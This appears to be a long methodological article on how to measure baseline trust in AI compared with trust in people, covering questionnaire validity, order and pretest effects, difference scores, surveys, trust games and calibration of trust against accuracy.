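Körber's three propensity items belong to a 19-item questionnaire that is mostly about a system the respondent has just used. Nobody can answer an item such as "The system state was always clear to me" before a task, so a researcher who wants a baseline has to ask the three general items separately. One of the three, "Automated systems generally work well", is a belief about performance, while another is the belief that one should be careful with unfamiliar systems. A person can easily agree with both. The description "good to excellent"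 in the table refers to omega, a coefficient similar to alpha, for all of the questionnaire's subscales. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert review of the questionnaire, finds that it follows 8 of 13 good practices in scale development and notes that two items were added only after the statistical analysis.

A scale's name is not enough to identify it. Pearson et al. (2016) gave 126 students a ten-item scale of "dispositional trust" before studying their trust in human and automated sources of information. The scale, which they credited to Merritt and Ilgen, included the item "I believe in human goodness". Kohn and colleagues credit the same two researchers with a six-item measure of dispositional trust in automation. A reader who sees only "Merritt's dispositional trust scale" in a methods section cannot tell whether participants rated people or machines.

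### Why the Jian scale is a poor baseline

The table does not include the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation, a 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues proposed in 1998 and published in a journal in 2000. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Every item refers to "the system". In the 1998 report, Jian and colleagues distinguish questionnaires about a particular person or system from those about a general propensity to trust.

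To build the scale, Jian and colleagues first had seven graduate students of linguistics or English judge which of 138 words were related to trust. After deletions and additions, 96 words remained. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, thinking of people, of automated systems or of trust in general. Words that rated high for trust rated low for distrust, with correlations of about −.95, so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. In a third experiment, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers then sorted the words into clusters and wrote one statement for each of 12 clusters. According to the same database's entry on the Jian scale, the original paper reported neither the scale's internal consistency nor any test of its validity, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

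McGrath and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence. In each of their first two studies, 270 Americans answered Merritt's and Frazier's questions and then read about one AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. In the first study, the application performed either well or badly. The car that performed badly, for example, braked suddenly several times and dropped the passenger off ten minutes late and three blocks from the destination. The second study varied the application's integrity. In the car story, the passenger either knew the price in advance or paid triple without warning.

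Scores on the Jian scale were much higher for the better versions, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for performance and 1.5 to 2.5 for integrity. Internal consistency was .94 in both studies. Participants with higher scores said they were more likely to use the application. McGrath and colleagues then reduced the scale to three statements about being confident in the AI assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies, a total of 362 people each answered either the full scale or the short one. The short scale had an internal consistency of .97 and also distinguished good assistants from bad ones.

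This is good evidence that the scale measures trust in a particular system, at least one that people have read about, but no evidence that it measures a disposition. Scores moved by well over a standard deviation depending on a short story. That sensitivity is useful after a task but undesirable in a baseline. Scores were also only loosely related to disposition. They correlated with the propensity to trust machines in most conditions, but not consistently when the application had performed badly, and they were mostly unrelated to the propensity to trust people.

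In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with a trustworthy or untrustworthy vehicle or chatbot. They found that the scale reached acceptable quality only after they removed some items and scored trust and distrust separately. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items but defended a single score, partly because internal consistency was high.

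That argument is weak, because a long scale can have a high alpha even when it measures two things. Suppose the seven positive items correlate at .70 with one another, as do the five negative ones, but positive items correlate with negative ones at only .40. The average over all 66 pairs is then .54, and alpha is .93, almost exactly the figure that McGrath and colleagues report. However, as they point out, the split may come partly from the wording, since all the distrust items are negative.

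The obvious way to turn the scale into a baseline is to replace "the system" with "AI". Such rewording is common, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the original items of their trust questionnaires. They warn that different terms for a technology change how people judge it, so a reworded scale needs fresh testing, which it rarely gets. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which focuses on this scale, also warns that altering a validated measure's components can easily undermine it.

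Some items can work poorly when they are reworded to ask about AI in general. "I am familiar with the system" becomes "I am familiar with AI", which measures experience. If a person's answer to this item rises from 2 to 7 after a year of using chatbots at work, their average over the 12 items rises by 0.42 points, even if they trust AI no more than before. Another item says that the system's action will have a harmful outcome. Even an AI enthusiast can agree with this about AI as a whole, since some system somewhere will do harm.

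Using nearly the same items before and after a task can also lead researchers to subtract one score from the other, even though the first is about AI in general and the second is about one system. To measure a change in trust in the chatbot, a researcher can describe or demonstrate the chatbot, give the Jian scale in its original form, and repeat the scale after the task. The first score then measures initial trust in that particular system, so the study still needs separate questions about general trust.

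Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that answers on the scale may also lean towards the positive end. If a study measures trust in people with a different questionnaire and subtracts that score from the score on this scale, people could appear to trust AI more only because of the choice of questionnaires.

### How specific the AI questions should be

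A question about "technology" may be too general for a baseline, just as the Jian scale may be too specific. Research on attitudes suggests that people's answers predict their behaviour better when the question and the behaviour concern the same thing. A small experiment from 2018 applied this idea to trust in machines. Its 55 participants filled in a questionnaire on the propensity to trust technology, a version of it with "automated agent" in place of "technology", and the 1993 questionnaire on everyday automated devices. They then played an investment game with a small humanoid robot called NAO, in which the size of their bets measured trusting behaviour.

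The "automated agent" version had higher internal consistency than the general one. It was also the only questionnaire of the three that significantly predicted both how trustworthy participants found the robot and how they bet.

With 55 people, however, a correlation has to reach about .27 to be statistically significant. If one questionnaire correlated with the bets at .28 and another at .25, only the first would be significant, although the two would predict the bets almost equally well. To show that the specific wording predicts better, a study has to test the difference between the two correlations directly, which requires more participants. The participants also answered both versions, so the contrast may have made them think harder about what "automated agent" meant.

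The result is still plausible, but "automated agent" is close to a description of the robot that participants were about to meet. A question about NAO itself would probably predict the bets better still, but it would not measure how the same person approaches a navigation system or a medical chatbot. Researchers could not use it to compare studies of different machines, and a baseline gap based on it would compare trust in people in general with trust in one kind of robot.

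How broad the question should be therefore depends on what the baseline is for. If it only needs to account for differences between participants in a chatbot study, asking about "AI chatbots" is sensible. If the study compares trust in AI with trust in people, or will be combined with studies of other systems, asking about the broader class is better. Adding one question about the narrower class takes participants little time and lets the researcher check whether the narrower wording does predict more.

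### The same session or days earlier

Kohn and colleagues place questions about propensity before any contact with the system, and questions about the system itself during or after the task. Because a long questionnaire interrupts the task, researchers usually give the Jian scale only at the end of a block of trials. According to Kohn and colleagues, Merritt and Ilgen designed their short measure for use before and after an experiment. Only the answers from before the experiment are a baseline, because experience with the system may affect the later ones, as it may have in Pearson and colleagues' 2026 study of faces.

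Most researchers ask the baseline questions a few minutes before the task, which is inexpensive and avoids losing participants between sessions. But a person in a good mood may give generous answers to both the baseline questions and the later ones, and someone who remembers just expressing distrust of AI may want to appear consistent. Both effects strengthen the correlation between baseline and later trust for reasons unrelated to a person's disposition to trust.

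Asking several days earlier weakens these effects. If propensity is as stable as Scholz and colleagues' results over about a year suggest, a week's gap reduces accuracy very little. The main drawback is dropout, which can distort the sample if wary people are less likely to return. For example, if a quarter of the participants average 2.5 for trust in AI and 60% of them return, while the rest average 4.0 and 90% return, the average among those who return is 3.73, compared with 3.63 in the full sample. Researchers can detect this by comparing the baseline answers of people who did and did not return.

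### Which questions come first

A study with two baselines also has to ask one before the other. The order can matter a lot when the questions are parallel, as a classic survey experiment from 1948 showed. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to report the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether American reporters should have the same freedom in the Soviet Union, 73% did. Many people evidently felt that they had to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own.

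Baseline trust questions are less political, and the order effect may be much smaller. It could also run in either direction. Someone who has just rated their trust in other people 5 out of 7 may feel it is only fair to give AI the same rating, which would shrink the baseline gap. Or they may compare AI with people and rate it lower for lacking human judgment, which would widen the gap.

Researchers can test whether order matters by randomly assigning half the participants to answer the questions about people first and the other half to answer those about AI first. They can also estimate the average gap between trust in people and trust in AI, free of order effects, by comparing the two groups' answers to their first set of questions. This estimate is less precise because it uses only half the data, and it does not show the gap for any individual.

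### Whether the baseline changes the result

Asking about trust may also affect what comes after both blocks. Participants may guess that the study is about trust and start looking for reasons to be suspicious. Researchers call this *pretest sensitization*, meaning that the first measurement changes how people respond to the experimental treatment.

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that tests whether asking baseline questions changes the effect of the experimental treatment. Researchers randomly assign participants to four groups, two that answer the baseline questions and two that don't. One group of each kind receives the treatment, and the other serves as a control. The table applies the design to an experiment on warnings about a manipulative chatbot, with invented averages for trust in the chatbot afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

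| | No warnings | Warnings | Effect of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline questions asked | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| No baseline questions | 4.6 | 4.1 | −0.5 |

Here the warnings lower trust by 0.8 points among participants who answered the baseline questions and by 0.5 among those who did not, so asking the questions added 0.3 points to the apparent effect. A study that asked every participant the baseline questions would have reported 0.8. For ordinary users, 0.5 is the better estimate, because they do not fill in a trust questionnaire before they open a chatbot.

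The design needs a large sample, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the study needs about 500 people in each of the four groups, 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that extra 0.3. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups takes about 500 people in total.

Solomon's design can also miss participants adjusting their later ratings to match their baseline answers. Those who started high will move up and those who started low will move down, so the averages may hardly change while the correlation between baseline and later trust rises. The groups without a baseline can't reveal this rise because they have no baseline answers to correlate with later trust. To test for it, a researcher can randomly assign people to answer the baseline either a week before the task or just before it, and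 see whether the correlation is stronger in the second group.

In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, all 540 participants answered the propensity questions before reading about the AI, and all of Smith and colleagues' participants gave baseline ratings before their conversation. These studies therefore can't show whether the questions changed the later answers.

### A worked protocol

*Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns everyday questions into database queries, used the basic arrangement. It measured participants' disposition to trust with Merritt's six items and their trust in the software itself with the Jian scale. The following example adds the precautions above. A researcher wants to know whether people are more willing to follow advice on home energy contracts from an AI chatbot or from a human adviser,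 and expects 600 people to complete two online sessions.

1. **Invite people to a study of household decisions.** Leave the word "trust" out of the title. Assign two-thirds of them at random to the baseline, and give the rest an equally long questionnaire about their energy use.

2. **Ask the baseline questions a week before the task.** Use Scholz and colleagues' six-statement versions about people and about automated technology, with the original wording and one response scale. Put each block on its own page and randomize which comes first.

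3. **Add two questions at the end.** One is "My tendency to trust AI chatbots is high", adapted from Merritt's scale and analysed separately. The other is an open question about which technologies the person had in mind.

4. **Run the task in the second session.** Assign each participant at random to the chatbot or the human adviser, ask nothing about trust beforehand, and record whether the person follows each piece of advice.

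5. **Measure trust in the particular adviser straight afterwards.** McGrath and colleagues' three items suit the chatbot. The version about a human adviser is a rewording, so check its internal consistency and do not assume that the two versions are equivalent.

6. **Check what the baseline did.** Compare later trust between the 400 people who answered the baseline and the 200 who did not. With a standard deviation of 1.2, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an overall shift of about 0.3 points. It is too small to show reliably whether the baseline changed the difference between the chatbot and the human adviser. Then compare the two block orders, and the baseline answers of people who did and did not return.

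7. **Publish the full wording.** Include any examples given to participants, the response scale, the order of the blocks, the internal consistency in this sample, and the month in which people answered.

If a second session is impossible, the baseline questions should come first, followed by the instructions, background questions, a practice round and then the task. The 200 people without a baseline are worth keeping in that case, because the shorter gap makes the baseline questions more likely to influence later answers.

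## Measuring which is trusted more, people or AI

A participant's baseline gap is their trust score for AI minus their trust score for people, so a positive gap means they trust AI more.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose four participants rate their trust in AI at 5, 4, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and their trust in other people at 3, 4, 4 and 1. Subtracting each person's rating of people from their rating of AI gives gaps of 2, 0, −1 and 3. The average gap is 1 point, the same as the difference between the two averages (4 for AI and 3 for people). The individual gaps also show that only two of the four trust AI more.

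A gap of one point means less on a ten-point scale than on a five-point scale, so researchers usually standardize it:

standardized gap = average gap ÷ standard deviation of the gaps

The four gaps have a standard deviation of 1.83, so the standardized gap is 1 ÷ 1.83, or 0.55. Researchers usually report this figure as Cohen's *d*.

Published studies rarely list individual gaps, but a reader can work out their standard deviation from the standard deviations of the two ratings and the correlation *r* between them:

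SD of gaps = √(SD for AI² + SD for people² − 2 × *r* × SD for AI × SD for people)

When the same people rate both AI and humans, *d* depends on how strongly their two ratings correlate. If both ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the average gap is half a point, *d* is 0.35 when the ratings are uncorrelated and 0.48 when they correlate at .45. Experiments that ask some people about AI and others about humans have no individual gaps, so their *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the ratings themselves, which would be 0.50 in this example. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing which *d* each one reports.

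An individual's gap is also less precise than the two scores behind it, because it contains the random errors of both. For two measures with equal spread:

consistency of the gap = (average consistency of the measures − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If two questionnaires each have a consistency of .90 and correlate at .45, the gap between a person's two scores has a consistency of .82. Two single questions, each with a consistency of .60, would correlate at only about .30 if the underlying relationship were the same. The gap between them would have a consistency of .43, so more than half of the variation in gaps between people would be random error. Most of this error cancels out in the average of a large sample, but a researcher could not safely sort individuals into those who trust AI more and those who trust people more.

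### When the two scores can be subtracted

Subtracting one trust score from the other makes sense only if both sets of questions use the same response scale and the same wording, except where they refer to people or AI. Converting a seven-point score to a five-point one does not make the scales match if one runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the other from "not at all" to "completely".

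Identical questions can measure trust in people and trust in AI differently. *Measurement invariance* means they measure both in the same way, so someone who trusts both equally gives equal answers about both. It requires that the same questions group together for people and for AI, that a given increase in trust raises the answers by the same amount, and that the answers start from the same level.

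The starting level is the most likely to differ. Suppose someone trusts people and AI equally and rates both 4 out of 5 for competence and for honesty. On the third statement, that they "mean well", the person gives people a 4 but AI a 1, because they don't believe software has intentions. The averages are 4 for people and 3 for AI, which gives a gap of −1 even though the person trusts both equally.

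Researchers can test for this by fitting two statistical models to the answers. One allows each question to measure trust differently for people and AI, and the other assumes it measures trust the same way for both. If the second model fits much worse, some questions work differently for people and AI, and researchers can identify them and exclude them when calculating the trust gap. The test needs several questions about people and several about AI, so it doesn't work for studies that ask only one question about each.

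If everyone's AI trust score were a point too low, the correlation between trust in people and trust in AI would stay the same, but every gap between the two scores would be wrong by a point. Scholz and colleagues' matched questionnaires can therefore be good evidence of whether there are two dispositions but weaker evidence of which is stronger. Their participants considered about a third of the statements on benevolence and integrity unanswerable for machines, so it is sensible to calculate the gap separately for competence. An overall gap near zero could combine a positive gap for competence with a negative one for benevolence.

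### Strangers, friends and family

*Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* by Zhang, Jing and Gu is the most detailed comparison of trust in AI with trust in different kinds of people. They surveyed 289 adults in China and 288 in the United States between September 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated people and AI on the same scale, from 1 ("very untrustworthy") to 5 ("very trustworthy").

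The researchers averaged the ratings for family, familiar relatives and close friends into one score, and those for unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends into another. Participants gave one rating each to strangers, embodied AI (which has a physical form) and disembodied AI (such as chatbots and other software).

The table gives the average gap in points, with *d* in brackets. Positive figures mean that participants trusted AI more.

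| AI compared with | China, embodied | China, disembodied | US, embodied | US, disembodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | −0.48 (−0.70) | −0.66 (−0.93) | −0.91 (−0.82) | −1.11 (−0.97) |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 0.84 (1.04) | 0.66 (0.77) | 0.25 (0.21) | 0.05 (0.04) |
| Strangers | 1.71 (1.72) | 1.53 (1.44) | 1.17 (0.87) | 0.97 (0.72) |

In both countries, participants trusted AI less than the people closest to them and more than strangers. Whether they report more trust in people or in AI therefore depends on which people they are asked about. Americans gave disembodied AI an average trust rating of 3.26, which was more than a point below family and close friends, not significantly different from ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives, and almost a point above strangers.

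To illustrate the formula, trust in China averaged 4.05 for embodied AI and 2.34 for strangers, with standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.91 and a correlation of .27. The standard deviation of the gaps is therefore about 0.99. Dividing the difference between the averages, 1.71, by this standard deviation gives the published 1.72.

Participants trusted embodied AI less than family and close friends, by 0.91 points in the United States and 0.48 in China. But the values of *d* are fairly close, at −0.82 and −0.70, because the Chinese participants differed less from one another.

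Trust in AI correlated with trust in the various groups of people at between .15 and .31 in China and between .17 and .24 in the United States. People who trusted strangers more also tended to trust AI slightly more, even though most of them trusted AI much more than strangers. Larger surveys have also found that the two kinds of trust are modestly related.

The single ratings of strangers and of each type of AI contain a good deal of random error, but this error would not create a gap of a point or more. It widens the spread of the gaps, which if anything makes *d* too small. To check the results, Zhang, Jing and Gu also used a questionnaire with several questions about AI, and trust in AI again fell between trust in close people and trust in distant people in both countries.

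A more serious problem is that participants may have understood "trustworthy" differently for AI and for people, even though the wording was the same. The examples of embodied AI included smart speakers, robot vacuum cleaners, drones and military robots. A vacuum cleaner is trustworthy if it works, but trusting a stranger means expecting that they won't cheat or attack you. With single ratings, there is no way to test whether the question measured the same thing in both cases (measurement invariance). The two types of AI also overlapped, since the examples of disembodied AI included Tmall Genie, which is a smart speaker.

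Americans trusted disembodied AI about as much as ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives, but the score for people averaged two weakly related ratings. Their internal consistency was only .38 in the American sample, which implies a correlation of about .23. Americans evidently did not see ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives as one group. They might trust disembodied AI less than ordinary friends and more than unfamiliar relatives, and the average would hide both differences.

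American answers to a separate four-item questionnaire on the propensity to trust had even lower consistency, at .26, compared with .72 in China. Zhang, Jing and Gu blame two of the items. One is about preferring to trust people despite sometimes suffering for it, and they suspect that Americans read it as a judgment about when trusting is rational. The questionnaire therefore lacks measurement invariance between the countries. This does not affect the gaps, which are measured without it, but it undermines the finding that propensity did not help to explain Americans' trust in AI. With a consistency of .26, a true correlation of .45 would shrink to .23 even if the other measure were perfectly reliable.

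The differences between the countries may not be due to nationality either. Both samples came from online panels and had an average age under 30, but 96% of the Chinese participants had at least an undergraduate education, compared with 71% of the Americans.

### Money and advice

Rating a stranger as untrustworthy has no consequences for the rater, so researchers have also compared how people making a decision treat AI and other humans.

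Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,077 Americans play the same kind of trust game as Scholz and colleagues' participants, but with an imaginary $1,000 instead of £10. The opponent's name was either "Michael" or "jdrx894". Some participants also saw "a robot" or "an artificial intelligence" after the name, and the rest saw only the name.

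Participants sent an average of about $498 to robots, $473 to AIs and $454 to opponents identified only by a name, but these differences were not significant. The opponent's name mattered more. Participants sent $507 to opponents named jdrx894 and $444 to those named Michael.

The differences are much smaller than those in the questionnaires. The amounts had a standard deviation of about $312, so robots were ahead by 0.14 standard deviations and AIs by 0.06. Because different people faced each opponent, a fair comparison measures the questionnaire gap against the spread of ratings in Zhang, Jing and Gu's study. Americans in that study rated embodied AI 1.11 standard deviations above strangers, which would be about $346 in this game.

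The discrepancy may arise partly because the researchers never told participants that the opponents with only a name were human. Someone could easily take a name like jdrx894 for a bot's. The game was also hypothetical, so it is closer to a questionnaire than to real behaviour. The amount a person sends also depends on generosity and taste for risk as well as trust.

Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, compared advice attributed to people with advice attributed to AI. In each of ten rounds, their 171 volunteers, most of them young women, saw four number cards and guessed whether a hidden fifth card was higher or lower than the fourth. One group had no help, one received suggestions said to come from earlier participants, and one received suggestions said to come from an AI algorithm that analysed the pattern. All the suggestions were actually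 random.

Participants made the suggested choice 5.02 times out of ten with the AI and 4.58 times with the humans. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the AI's suggestions at 2.53 out of 5 and in the humans' at 2.16. Sharan and Romano conclude that people trust AI more than they trust other people.

The choices are weak evidence for this. If each random suggestion was equally likely to be "higher" or "lower", someone who ignored them all would still match about five out of ten by chance. The AI group matched no more often than that, so there is no sign that they followed the AI. The human group matched slightly less often than chance, which looks more like a mild aversion to the earlier participants' advice. The published *p*-value of .043 for the difference also comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .085.

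The difference in the trust ratings is more reliable, since it is also significant on a two-sided test. But both averages are below the middle of the scale, and the descriptions favoured the AI. The AI was described as having analysed the pattern, and the humans only as people who had played before. In their comments, participants dismissed these humans as unknown and lacking expertise. A fairer comparison would be between the AI and a person who had studied the pattern.

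Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran a newer and much larger experiment, using real money, in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil talk to a chatbot for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The researchers varied how humanlike the chatbot was. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and stuck to facts.

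Participants then played a trust game with the AI, using 100 points that they could convert into a cash bonus. Across all six countries combined, making the AI seem more human did not make people trust it with more points. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002), and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.20.

Reactions varied by country. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with a humanlike appearance but a factual manner lowered it. These results are exploratory because only about 100 people saw each version in each country. They still suggest that a baseline gap measured with one style of chatbot in one country may not apply to other styles or countries.

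Nobody in this experiment played with a human partner, so the game cannot show whether people trust AI more than humans. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did ask participants directly whether they would trust this AI system more than other humans, but they did not report a separate result for that question in the published article.

The direct question makes the comparison explicit, but it doesn't show how much participants trust either one. Someone who rates AI at 2 and people at 1 would give the same answer as someone who rates them at 5 and 4. The question also compares a single chatbot with people in general. Because participants answered it after the conversation, it measures how they felt about that chatbot afterwards rather than their baseline trust.

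### Surveys of the public

Surveys reach a wider range of people, but they often compare AI with a group that has a poor reputation. The Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, compared trust in chatbots with trust in politicians. According to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

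The question covers the same kind of behaviour for politicians and "your chatbot", which makes it a better comparison than many. But politicians are a poor stand-in for people in general, and respondents have probably chosen their chatbot. It would be fairer to compare the chatbot with "your doctor" or "your accountant".

Summaries of this result can also report a comparison that nobody measured. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the two percentages do not imply this. If everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, only 30% trust the chatbot alone. That share reaches 58% only if nobody trusts both. To find the true share, an analyst has to compare each respondent's two answers.

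Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the difference between 58% and 28% as "thirty percent more people". The difference is 30 percentage points, which means about twice as many people.

The survey round described in this article had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, or about 15 per country, which is too few to draw conclusions about any single country. A separate summary from the Collective Intelligence Project, with a sample of about 1,058, puts trust in one's chatbot at 50% rather than 58%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that difference, so the two figures probably come from different rounds or different ways of counting the answers. In the same summary, 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

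The polling company Ipsos comes closer to comparing trust in AI with trust in people in general, but only on fairness. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in Ipsos' 2025 survey, 54% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, while 45% trusted other people not to. Ipsos (2024) found that in 29 of 32 countries, respondents who thought humans were more likely than AI to discriminate outnumbered those who thought the opposite. However, someone who considers AI less prejudiced than people may still not trust it to get the facts right.

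People trust AI much less when the alternative is an expert. In an October 2026 poll of 1,000 millennial parents and 1,000 other Americans, one in seven Americans trusted AI chatbots as much as a doctor, according to Talker News' *Trust robots over doctors?* (2026). This commercial poll deserves little weight alone, but its result fits Zhang, Jing and Gu's study, where trust in AI relative to people depended on which people it was compared with.

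Some headlines about trust are based on survey questions that didn't ask about trust. According to the subheading of Werdmuller's (2026) *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*, nearly half of young AI users (48%) trust AI more than the people around them. In the survey it discusses, by the Knight Foundation and Ipsos, 48% of high-school-aged chatbot users reported feeling freer to speak to chatbots than to those people. As Werdmuller points out, young people hold back because they fear being judged, and they believe a chatbot won't judge them. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a crush for this reason may still trust a parent more on whether a mole looks dangerous.

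### Trust in AI and trust in its makers

The same teenager may also forget that a company can store the conversation. Surveys that measure both trust in a chatbot's answers and trust in its maker to handle personal data get different results for the two. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers three rounds from March to August 2025, found that people trust their AI chatbots but not the companies that make them.

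Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports less trust in AI itself, based on surveys in Europe and the United States, but again people trust the makers even less. The two accounts may differ on AI partly because "your chatbot" is a familiar product, while "AI" brings to mind everything from job losses to weapons.

A survey that mixes trust in AI with trust in the companies that make it is hard to use as a baseline. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures trust in AI mainly by asking whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing. Someone could answer "not much" because they dislike a company's owner, even if they rely on its chatbot every day and find its answers accurate. A researcher who compared these answers with trust in people would therefore be comparing people with brands rather than with AI itself.

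The two attitudes are still related. In Michel and Siegrist's Swiss survey, people who trusted the companies and authorities responsible for AI also trusted AI more. To separate them, a study can ask about both in the same words, for example how far respondents trust AI chatbots to act in users' interests, and how far they trust the companies that make the chatbots to do so.

The effect of people's opinion of a company on the baseline gap depends on who employs the human. If a chatbot and a human adviser both recommend energy contracts for the same supplier, distrust of the supplier should lower trust in both, and much of it will cancel out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If only the chatbot represents the supplier and the human works for an independent charity, the gap will include people's opinion of the supplier.

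## What the difference between the two baselines shows about calibration

Higher baseline trust in AI than in people may be justified rather than a sign of overtrust. If an AI is right more often than the people who would otherwise do the job, someone who trusts both equally has misjudged at least one of them. To judge calibration, researchers therefore need to compare trust in the AI and trust in the people with how accurate each is.

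### One gap, two errors

Suppose participants say what percentage of questions they expect an AI and a human adviser to get right. If *t* is the expected accuracy and *r* the true accuracy, a participant's error about an adviser is *t* − *r*. A positive error is overtrust and a negative one is undertrust. Rearranging the terms for the two advisers gives:

(*t* for AI − *t* for human) − (*r* for AI − *r* for human) = (*t* for AI − *r* for AI) − (*t* for human − *r* for human)

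The gap in expectations minus the gap in accuracy equals the error about the AI minus the error about the human. If the two errors are equal, they cancel out, however large they are.

In a hypothetical quiz with four answer choices per question, the AI is right 75% of the time and the human 60%, so the true gap is 15 percentage points. The table shows three invented participants.

| | Expects of AI | Expects of human | Gap | Error about AI | Error about human |
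|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 75 | 15 | +15 | +15 |
| Ben | 60 | 45 | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| Carla | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | +15 |

Anna and Ben both have the right gap, but Anna overtrusts both advisers and Ben undertrusts both. Carla's gap is wrong, although she is the only one who judges the AI correctly. A correct gap therefore shows only that a person's errors about the two advisers are equal. If the gap is wrong, the person misjudges at least one adviser, but the gap doesn't show which.

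Whether this matters depends on the choice people face. If Anna and Ben have to pick one of the advisers, both correctly pick the AI. But suppose they can also answer by themselves, and each knows they would get 70% right. Anna will follow whichever adviser she is given, because she expects more than 70% from either. Compared with answering alone, she will get 5 more answers in 100 right with the AI and 10 fewer with the human. Ben will follow neither adviser, so he avoids the loss but also misses the gain.

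Averages can also hide the problem. In a sample with equal numbers of Annas and Bens, the average expectations are 75% and 60%, so the sample looks perfectly calibrated even though everybody is wrong by 15 points about both advisers. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the average absolute error, which measures how far off each person's guess was, whether too high or too low.

A group's average estimate of an AI's accuracy can be close to correct even when individual estimates are far off. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21" for images, and its "Over 21" recommendations were right 73.3% of the time. One group of participants estimated this figure at 70.9% on average, only 2.4 points too low, but their individual estimates were off by an average of 14.4 points. In another group, the average estimate was 8.2 points too low and the average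 absolute error was 20.5 points. Participants gave these estimates after the experiment, so they are not baselines, but an average baseline can hide individual errors in the same way.

### Why a rating is not a percentage

Most baseline questionnaires produce ratings, which cannot be converted into percentages of accuracy because "agree" is not an amount of accuracy. For example, a 4 on a five-point scale is 80% of the highest score, but it is 75% of the way from the lowest answer, 1, to the highest.

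A rating also depends on how accurate the person thinks the adviser needs to be. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time about both films and drug doses might still rate their trust at 4 for films and 1 for doses, because one wrong dose in five would be intolerable.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make ratings easier to interpret by setting cut-offs for a nine-item questionnaire on trust in technology. After watching short videos about police facial recognition or paying by facial recognition, 938 people answered the questionnaire and picked one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers used these descriptions to divide the five-point scores into ranges. They treat the lowest scores as undertrust and the highest as possible overtrust.

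But this procedure doesn't measure how often the systems identify the right person, so it can't show whether people's trust is well calibrated. Even moderate trust is overtrust if a system picks out the wrong person half the time, and complete trust is well calibrated if the system never makes a mistake. Beltrão and colleagues do stress that a score needs to be interpreted in the context of the system. They also had to merge the seven descriptions into four before the scores for neighbouring descriptions differed significantly in both studies, so even people's own descriptions of their trust match their scores only roughly.

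Since neither AI as a class nor humanity has a single accuracy, researchers have to test calibration on a particular task, with particular advisers.

### Asking for expected errors

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants to estimate a number that has a true value. Before the task, they can ask, "Out of 100 questions like these, how many do you think the AI will get wrong?" and then ask the same question about the human adviser. An answer of 10 means an expected accuracy of 90%, which researchers can compare directly with the actual accuracy.

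The question needs some care:

- **Show the kind of question and the possible answers.** Ben's 45% for the human is a reasonable guess when there are four options. On a yes-or-no question it would mean that the human does worse than a coin toss.
- **Separate the kinds of error if they matter.** Suppose 10 slides in 100 show a hidden soldier. An aid that always answers "no soldier" is right 90% of the time and misses every soldier. Participants should estimate missed soldiers and false alarms separately.
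- **Define a correct answer.** In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), people expected different responses to identical queries depending on whether they imagined asking an AI or another person. The researchers suspect that people expect more objective information from AI. For a question such as whether to leave a job, a participant might therefore judge the two advisers by different standards.
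- **Test the human adviser too.** "A human adviser" has no accuracy until real people have answered the same questions.

An answer of 50% may mean "half the time" or "I have no idea". Biswas and colleagues' experiment with three AI tasks included a way to distinguish the two. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right, then said what their estimate would be if its next answer turned out to be correct and if it turned out to be wrong.

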